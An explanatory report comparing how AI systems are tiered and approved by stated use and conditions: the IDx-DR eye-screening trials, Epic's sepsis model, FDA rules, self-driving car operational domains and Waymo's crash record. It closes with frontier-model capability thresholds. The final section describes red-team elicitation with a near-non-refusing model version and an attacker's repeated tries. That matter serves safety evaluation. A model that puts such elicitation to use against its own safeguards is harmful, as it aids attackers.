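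Both results exceeded their goals, but the sensitivity result does not show conclusively that the true sensitivity is above 85%, because its confidence interval extends below that figure. To succeed, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The researchers could fully analyse the results of 198 patients with the disease. If a system's true sensitivity were 87.2%, a trial would need about 900 such patients to have an even chance of showing that it exceeds 85%.

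The system flagged 173 of the 198 and missed 25. Outside a trial, those 25 people would have gone home with advice to return in a year, and treatable damage could have progressed in the meantime. Judged by the photographs, only one of them had sight-threatening disease. When the researchers also counted swelling visible only on the scans, the system missed four of 51 sight-threatening cases.

It also flagged 65 of the 621 patients who had no retinopathy or only a mild form. This kind of error does less harm than a missed case. The patient loses time and may worry, but a specialist examines every referred patient, so the mistake should not lead to unnecessary treatment. A missed case goes undetected until the next screening or until the patient notices a problem.

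The goals reflect this difference only weakly. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, a system that only just met both goals would miss 30 cases and refer 140 people unnecessarily. At the rates measured in the trial, the system would miss about 26 cases and refer about 74 people unnecessarily.

The cases IDx-DR misses are easier to accept when compared with those that specialists miss. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye specialists who examined patients by hand found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. If half of patients attend and specialists find 73% of the cases among them, about 37% of all cases are found. IDx-DR could match that by reaching 42% of patients, provided that those who attend are as likely to have the disease as those who don't.

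The FDA created a new class II device type for IDx-DR, which is retinal diagnostic software. Makers of such software have to measure its sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, they also have to give users a summary of the testing that describes the patients and the clinical environment. The rules set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so a competing device could be in the same class with different performance goals.

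### The same system in a diabetes hospital

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, compared with 87.2% in the practices. Some of the drop probably came from harder conditions, such as novice photographers and patients not selected for a clear diagnosis. But Abràmoff and colleagues also used a stricter standard. In the laboratory, experts had judged the same pictures as the software, so they could not count damage outside the frame.

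*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's use on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. The system graded only 63.4% of them, because staff could not photograph 10.5% and the software rejected the pictures of another 26.1%. In the American trial, the system gave a result for 96.1% of patients with a completed reference grading.

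Much of the difference arose because operators in the trial could retake poor pictures and use eye drops to widen the pupils. Nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops. The German team allowed neither, because it wanted to imitate a busy clinic with no eye doctor present. The system graded only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm. Practice also mattered. A medical student's share of unusable pictures fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

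The patients also differed. The youngest was eight, and some had already had laser treatment on the retina, so many would have fallen outside the American intended use. Patients whose pictures the system rejected had a mean age of 61, compared with 46 for those it could grade. A clinic that relied on the system in this way would therefore still have to send many of its older patients to a specialist.

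The software's errors were mostly on the safer side. When it gave a grade, it overstated the severity of disease in 41% of patients and understated it in 4.8%, compared with a specialist's examination. Hunfeld and colleagues still concluded that a physician should supervise the software, which would remove the main advantage of an autonomous system.

### Sepsis alerts at different hospitals

In the German study, the clearest sign of trouble was a missing result, which staff could see. A model can also keep producing scores in a setting where they are less reliable. The best-known case involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

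In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 cases.

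Some of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who considered this imprecise but said Epic's analysis was not wrong. However, the model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65.

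The model's performance also depended on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, which would mean the model was weakest in the hospitals that most needed it.

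Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For a fair comparison, they found the alert threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

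| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but the same score still meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The two weaker results came from large referral hospitals, which treat more complicated patients.

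Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the alerts would catch. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alerts would have caught only about 42% of all cases there. Clinicians also saw the new alerts during the study and may have ordered tests and antibiotics because of them. Since the researchers identified sepsis partly from such orders, this could have made the model look more accurate.

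All four sites had adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it, so the study can't show how the model would perform without this step. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally. An intended use such as "predicts sepsis in adult inpatients" would apply equally well to all four sites but wouldn't specify the right threshold for any of them.

### Predetermined change control plans

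Adjusting a model to each hospital creates a regulatory problem, because a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without another application, as long as they follow the plan and keep the device within its intended use. According to Innolitics, IDx-DR's clearance in 2021, before the law took effect, included a protocol to limit the risk of changes to the algorithm.

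Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system wants to support a second camera. Its plan could require staff at several practices to photograph patients with both cameras, and set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for the software when used with the new one. The maker can release the update if the software meets those minimums. The plan does not authorize an update that fails the test or one that detects a different disease.

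This safeguard works only if the test can detect a decline in performance. With 198 diseased patients, as in the IDx-DR trial, the margin of error on sensitivity is about plus or minus five percentage points. A test of that size could easily miss a fall from 87% to 84%, and several such updates in a row could add up to a serious loss of sensitivity. Comparing each new version with the original, as well as with the previous version, would make gradual decline easier to detect. The maker would also need new test cases from time to time, because it could tune the software to pictures that were used repeatedly.

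Change plans work well for updates the device maker can describe in advance, such as retraining a sepsis model on a hospital's own records. They work much less well for a product built on another company's language model. If that company replaces the model, the device maker may not know what has changed, let alone have described it beforehand.

### Language models without a single intended use

A general-purpose language model can summarise a discharge letter, suggest a diagnosis or respond to someone with chest pain, though its developer may not have declared any of these as an intended use. IDx-DR answers one question with one of two possible answers, so researchers can count its errors in a trial. A chatbot has no fixed set of questions, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it handles rare but urgent ones, such as a description of a possible heart attack.

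Whether device rules apply depends heavily on what the maker claims. The FDA largely leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone, and in January 2026 it extended this policy to some wearables that take readings such as blood pressure without piercing the skin. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to check that their claims, labels and marketing concern general wellness and not specific diseases. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that functions which suggest clinical decisions or time-critical use can also bring a product under FDA control.

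A separate exemption covers decision-support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

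The last criterion is about the catch rate. The FDA reasons that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when rushed, so it does not exempt software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, from regulation as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not defined when a decision is time-critical.

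Language models fit the fourth criterion poorly. The FDA recommends that makers describe the data and validation behind the software and identify the sources for its recommendations. But a model can generate a convincing rationale that has little to do with how it produced the answer, and a doctor who checks only the rationale may approve a wrong recommendation. Being able to review the evidence may not be enough either, since the radiologists in the mammogram study had the images in front of them and still missed most of the AI's errors.

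Software that recommends treatment to patients does not qualify for this exemption. A chatbot sold for that purpose is a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if the risk is low. A general assistant whose developer claims no medical purpose could give patients the same advice and remain outside the rules, even though following bad advice would harm them just as much.

By late 2026 the FDA was considering a different approach. In August it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the framework's two axes, which are how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, calls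 this a meaningful advance. The framework is close to the harm formula, since independence lowers the catch rate and consequence is the harm per uncaught error. But the 2014 matrix already had similar axes, and neither scheme includes how often the software will err in a particular hospital.

The paper sets no binding rules and drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). One dispute is over who should answer for a tool's safety and performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to do so, on the grounds that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That argument is strong for design and testing before sale, but weaker for performance after sale, because the sepsis studies found large differences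 between hospitals, and a developer can't measure those without each hospital's records. A workable division would be for developers to supply the means to test a tool locally and for hospitals to run the test.

The EU also relies on the maker's stated purpose. Under its device regulation, the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation define a product's intended purpose. General-purpose software is not a medical device merely because people use it in healthcare. A language model marketed for diagnosis falls under the regulation's software rule and will usually be in class IIa or higher. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI devices that need an independent assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device regulations, including the software rule, but kept intended purpose as the basis.

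### How well the tiers track stakes and difficulty

Medical device tiers track the severity of harm fairly well. The international matrix, IEC 62304 and the EU rule all put software that could contribute to a death above software that could cause only a minor injury. The tiers depend less on how many people an error could affect. A sepsis model used in 731 hospitals has the same tier as one used in a single hospital, though a faulty update could affect all 731 at once. US classes also depend partly on novelty, since a new type of device starts in class III even if it could do little harm.

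Difficulty has much less influence on the tier. The main exception is time pressure, which can turn exempt decision support into a regulated device because doctors have less chance to catch its errors. Otherwise, regulators account for difficulty in individual authorisations. For example, the FDA reviewed IDx-DR on evidence from ordinary practices with novice operators, and the device's intended use excluded patients already diagnosed with retinopathy. Such trial evidence is better than a laboratory score, but its value depends on whether the trial resembles the places where people later use the device.

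A declared use also does little to keep a device in its intended setting. American doctors may generally use an authorised device for other purposes if they judge it appropriate, and a hospital can install a sepsis model without checking how it performs on its own patients. The IDx-DR software applies one limit at every use by rejecting pictures of poor quality. In the German hospital, it gave no grade in 228 cases for this reason. But the software checks only the picture's focus, colour, exposure and field of view, so staff must still confirm that the patient is an adult with no earlier diagnosis.

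## Self-driving cars approved for stated conditions

A self-driving car also works only within declared limits, but conditions can change during a journey, such as when rain starts, a lane closes or a traffic light fails. The maker has to state in advance which conditions the car can handle, and the car has to detect when it is outside them.

Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the car industry's terms for automated driving, the operational design domain (ODD), or the conditions a system is designed for, can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO 34503, the international standard for writing such specifications, groups the conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environment (weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the car's own speed). A specification for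 an imaginary city taxi might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets | Freeways, unpaved roads, closed lanes |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Above 45 mph |
| Weather | Dry or light rain | Snow, ice, floods, thick fog |
| Light | Daylight, or night with street lamps | Unlit roads at night |
| Traffic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians, school buses | Parades, junctions where police direct traffic |
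| Connectivity | Satellite positioning and a link to remote staff | Loss of either for more than ten seconds |

The ODD is separate from the level of automation, which describes how much of the driving the system does. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a person supervises. At level 3, it drives by itself, but a person must take over when asked. At level 4, it can bring the car to safety without anyone's help. Systems at all three levels work only within an ODD, and only level 5 has no such limits. A level 4 shuttle might run at 15 mph around a single campus, while a level 2 system might work on every motorway in a country, so the level is a poor guide to how difficult an environment the system can handle.

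### From stated conditions to a safe stop

Setting a separate limit for each condition is not enough, because conditions interact. The taxi may be safe at 45 mph on a dry road and safe at lower speeds in light rain, but unable to stop in time at 45 mph in light rain. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the list of conditions and their ranges the taxonomy, and the relations between them the ontology. They argue that experts can often state the ranges but find many of the relations almost impossible to define beforehand, so ODDs are often incomplete.

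Their alternative is to build the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition i gets a function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 for conditions unlike it. The score of a new condition x is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

and x is inside the domain if the score reaches a set threshold. If a wet evening scores 0.6 against one recorded drive, 0.5 against another and 0 against the rest, its total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The method captures relations that no expert wrote down, but it compares only the quantities that somebody chose to record. If the data do not include whether the traffic lights have power, a blackout gets the same score as an ordinary evening.

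**Deriving scenarios.** Testers turn the specification into situations to try, such as driving at night in rain, and then choose exact values for each. Twenty conditions with five values each make about 95 trillion combinations, too many to test, so testers pick the ones they think matter.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, in simulations and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. This is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, but it shows that a level 4 label is no evidence of competence. The tests also uncovered unsafe scenarios that nobody had known about, which shows that scenario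 testing can find some conditions missing from the original list.

A self-driving car has to detect when it has left the conditions it was approved for. It can measure its speed and position directly, but it has to recognise a closed lane or a police officer's signal, often with the same cameras and software it uses to drive. If it fails to detect the cones closing a lane, it will enter the lane and also fail to detect that it has left its approved conditions.

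More sensitive detection leads to more unnecessary stops. Suppose the taxi leaves its domain on one trip in 1,000, and its monitor catches 95% of these cases but raises a false alarm on 1% of other trips. In 100,000 trips, the monitor would catch 95 departures, miss five and cause 999 unnecessary stops.

J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 4, the car must reach this state without human help. Pulling over is usually safer than driving on, but it can be the wrong response. In San Francisco in October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an amendment to the UN's draft rules that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre"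 in one table with wording about fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. "Mitigated" is more accurate because stopping may lower the risk without minimizing it.

When a condition is missing from the list, testers don't derive scenarios from it and the monitor has no rule for it. A maker could program the car to treat anything unfamiliar as outside its domain, but city streets are full of unfamiliar things, so the car would stop constantly. If the car instead treats unfamiliar things as inside its domain, it will drive through conditions that nobody has tested.

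### Legal standards in late 2026

None of the main legal regimes sets a maximum crash rate.

| Regime | Main requirement | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Human benchmark |
| United Nations | A safety case showing no unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent and careful person's | Safety argument with a human benchmark |
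| US federal government | Vehicle safety standards, crash reports and recalls | No test of driving skill before use |
| California | A permit for a declared ODD | Approval for stated conditions |
| Texas | State authorisation, based largely on the company's own statements | Basic conditions for operating |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles that aim for the "careful and competent" standard and for safer roads overall. When deciding whether to approve a vehicle, ministers assess it for the places and circumstances in which it will drive itself, known as its operational design domain (ODD). The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

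The British phrase resembles the criminal test for careless driving, which is whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would. A court can apply this test to a single manoeuvre, such as running a red light. Converting the test into a crash rate is much harder, because nobody records how many miles competent and careful people drive or how often they crash.

The UN vehicle standards forum adopted its rules for self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States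 among the supporters.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that makers had to describe the geography, roads, weather, lighting and other road users in the system's operational design domain (ODD), run an audited safety management system, record driving data and report safety problems after release. The draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no measurable performance target. The lack of a target lets one rule cover both a campus shuttle and a motorway lorry, but it also leaves each authority to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

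In the months before the UN rules were adopted, experts were still working out how the rules related to the ODD. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) lists a proposal for the official guidance that would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared ODD. This is close to the harm calculation for an acceptable error rate. Another listed proposal noted that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. Two cities could therefore have the same listed conditions even if drivers in one routinely ignore red lights.

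American federal law has no standard for how well an automated system must drive. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can demand a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on future guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and emergency responders, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Comments are open until July 2027. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not write the UN text into its own regulations.

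US states decide much of what a company must do before deploying self-driving cars. California requires the company to declare its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves, and to certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it. Texas requires less. Under a 2025 law, a company running driverless commercial vehicles must get state authorisation by stating, among other things, that the vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails.

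### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most published evidence on driverless cars. Its researchers compared the cars with human drivers in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, driven in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo publishes rates and percentage differences, from which crash counts can be calculated.

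| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

These intervals treat the human rates as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Even so, the reductions are far too large to be due to chance. The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

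The figures count crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared to an expected 169. These made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo adjusts the human benchmark

The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Crash rates also vary within a county, so Waymo weights each area's human rate by the share of Waymo's driving done there. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. If the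 fleet has 2.4 crashes per million miles, its rate is 14% below the city average but 50% below the rate for people driving in the same places.

The adjustment is fair, because passengers would otherwise travel the same streets with a human driver. But it makes the percentage reduction depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate differed little between San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86). The human benchmarks were 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

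Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, since Waymo must report every known crash with an alleged injury, but it relies on national estimates, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

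Waymo's comparison with human drivers still has limits. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the generally higher crash rates late at night. None of the cities has much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard. In other research, Waymo uses a stricter model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

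### Freeways and deaths

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, but its human benchmark covers only surface streets, so the crash reductions don't show that its cars are safe on freeways. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile because they have no traffic lights or crossing pedestrians, but crashes at freeway speeds are more dangerous. If Waymo counted freeway miles against the surface-street benchmark, its cars would look better just because freeways have fewer crashes. A fair comparison needs separate freeway mileage and a human crash rate for freeways.

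The evidence on deaths is also limited. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, three or four fatal crashes would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, even zero fatal crashes over that distance would rule out only rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The national figure also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

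Waymo's published table combines deaths with serious injuries, and the three crashes in this category are too few to estimate a death rate. A death can also have little to do with the car's driving. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The serious-injury count may be slightly low, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it has not obtained the police report in time.

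The large fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but how much lower is unknown. If the cars have a rare but especially deadly kind of failure, deaths could fall by much less than injuries.

### Independent checks and criticism

Outside researchers have reached broadly similar conclusions, though they often rely on the same crash reports and on mileage from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the comparison covered about 50 million miles.

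CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as the exception to this pattern. However, Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, one of its better results. The two analyses may not contradict each other, since they cover different mileage and count different crashes, but a city's ranking can depend on the method used.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical of the IIHS result because crash data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that a trade association of American insurers wants better data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently. This is sensible,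 because a car covered in sensors could crash less often and still cost more to insure if each repair were expensive.

Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this explains little of their lower rate of injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people in the latest cars with modern driver assistance. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it was not fully independent.

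*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results are consistent with the large reductions in crashes at intersections. The mix doesn't show how often crashes happen, so the results support only part of Waymo's claim.

### Failures in unusual surroundings

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that replies slowed, cars stood still in junctions and traffic backed up. Waymo suspended its service.

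Each car's behavior was reasonable on its own, but it caused harm because so many cars did the same thing at once. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour together. If 1,000 cars each normally send one request every five hours, the workers receive 200 an hour. If a blackout makes each car send five requests an hour, they receive 5,000. A test with one car and an attentive operator would not reveal this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

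School buses are much more common than blackouts. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars passed stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. In December 2025 the company issued a recall for a software fix that it said had reached the whole fleet by 17 November. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

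Waymo reported no collisions with these buses or the children around them in its recall filing. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, by some estimates tens of millions of times a year. Without a count of how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped bus, nobody can tell whether they did worse than human drivers. But the cars were breaking a clear rule in an ordinary part of their domain, and the first attempted fix apparently failed to stop them.

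CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that marked closed ramps. After incidents in May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides, made changes and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

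On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson who called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. After the DMV's decision, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

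Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so the DMV acted on near misses. Acting on them seems justified, because repeated entries into work zones after a correction are good evidence that the fault remains, and a single crash in one could kill several workers.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still developing a remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view. A system that recognised every hand signal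 in a test could still fail in this situation, because it also has to remember an instruction while it can't see the officer.

### Narrowing and widening the domain

A developer whose car misses a safety standard can improve the car or remove the conditions in which it does badly. Removing them lowers the average failure rate without any change to the software, but whether this makes the roads safer depends on the standard. Suppose a regulator allows three crashes per million miles, and two cars both miss the limit:

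| Crashes per million miles | Dry roads (90% of miles) | Snow (10% of miles) | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Car A | 1 | 24 | 3.3 |
| Car B | 3 | 6 | 3.3 |

If both developers exclude snow, both cars meet the limit. This is clearly an improvement for car A, which now drives only on roads where it has half as many crashes as people do. For car B it is a mistake, because the car stays on dry roads, where it does worse than people, and no longer drives in snow, where it would have prevented crashes. A human benchmark for each condition would instead allow car B only in snow.

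Avoiding hard journeys also makes a company's safety record look better, so a crash rate should always come with a description of where and when the cars drove.

Each expansion needs new evidence because success in the old domain may not carry over. Waymo's record on surface streets is excellent, yet its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed freeway lanes. Approval by ODD let the DMV respond without stopping the whole service. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit. The company could continue on city streets, where its evidence is strongest, while it worked on the freeway problem.

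Approving a car for stated conditions works best when the company can enforce the limits with a map, a speed cap or a timetable. Keeping cars off freeways is simple. Avoiding school buses is harder, but a company could suspend service near schools when the buses run. Austin's school district asked Waymo to do this, and the company refused. A car can encounter a power cut or an unexpected hand signal on any street, even if its approval excludes them. The developer therefore has to show that the car can either drive safely in these conditions or stop without creating a new danger, including when hundreds of other cars are trying to do the same.

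## Frontier model tiers based on capability

The policies of frontier model developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Developers start from a few catastrophes that a model might make possible, because they cannot list the conditions a general-purpose model will face the way a robotaxi maker can list the roads and weather its cars can handle. Customers use the same model to draft letters, write software and look for security flaws.

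### From a severe threat to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step from identifying a threat to approving a release. It defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if AI could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, people could not already do the same thing with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

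For each area, OpenAI defines the ability that would make the harm more likely. In biology, one fear is that people with only basic technical training could create known threats. A model reaches the threshold if it gives these novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A model that only repeats a textbook does not reach it, since novices could already read the textbook.

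Testers then try to find the most a determined attacker could get out of the model. They use a version that almost never refuses, the most powerful settings and the best supporting software they have. They run automated tests first, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Experts may then investigate further, for example with laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

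Judging a model by its best performance makes sense when the danger is an attacker. Suppose a model produces a working attack on one try in ten. A firm would not accept that success rate from an agent that handles refunds. But an attacker who can check each result and try 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one working attack, if the tries are independent. The model's unreliability protects the victim only when failed attempts have serious consequences for the attacker, such as exposure.

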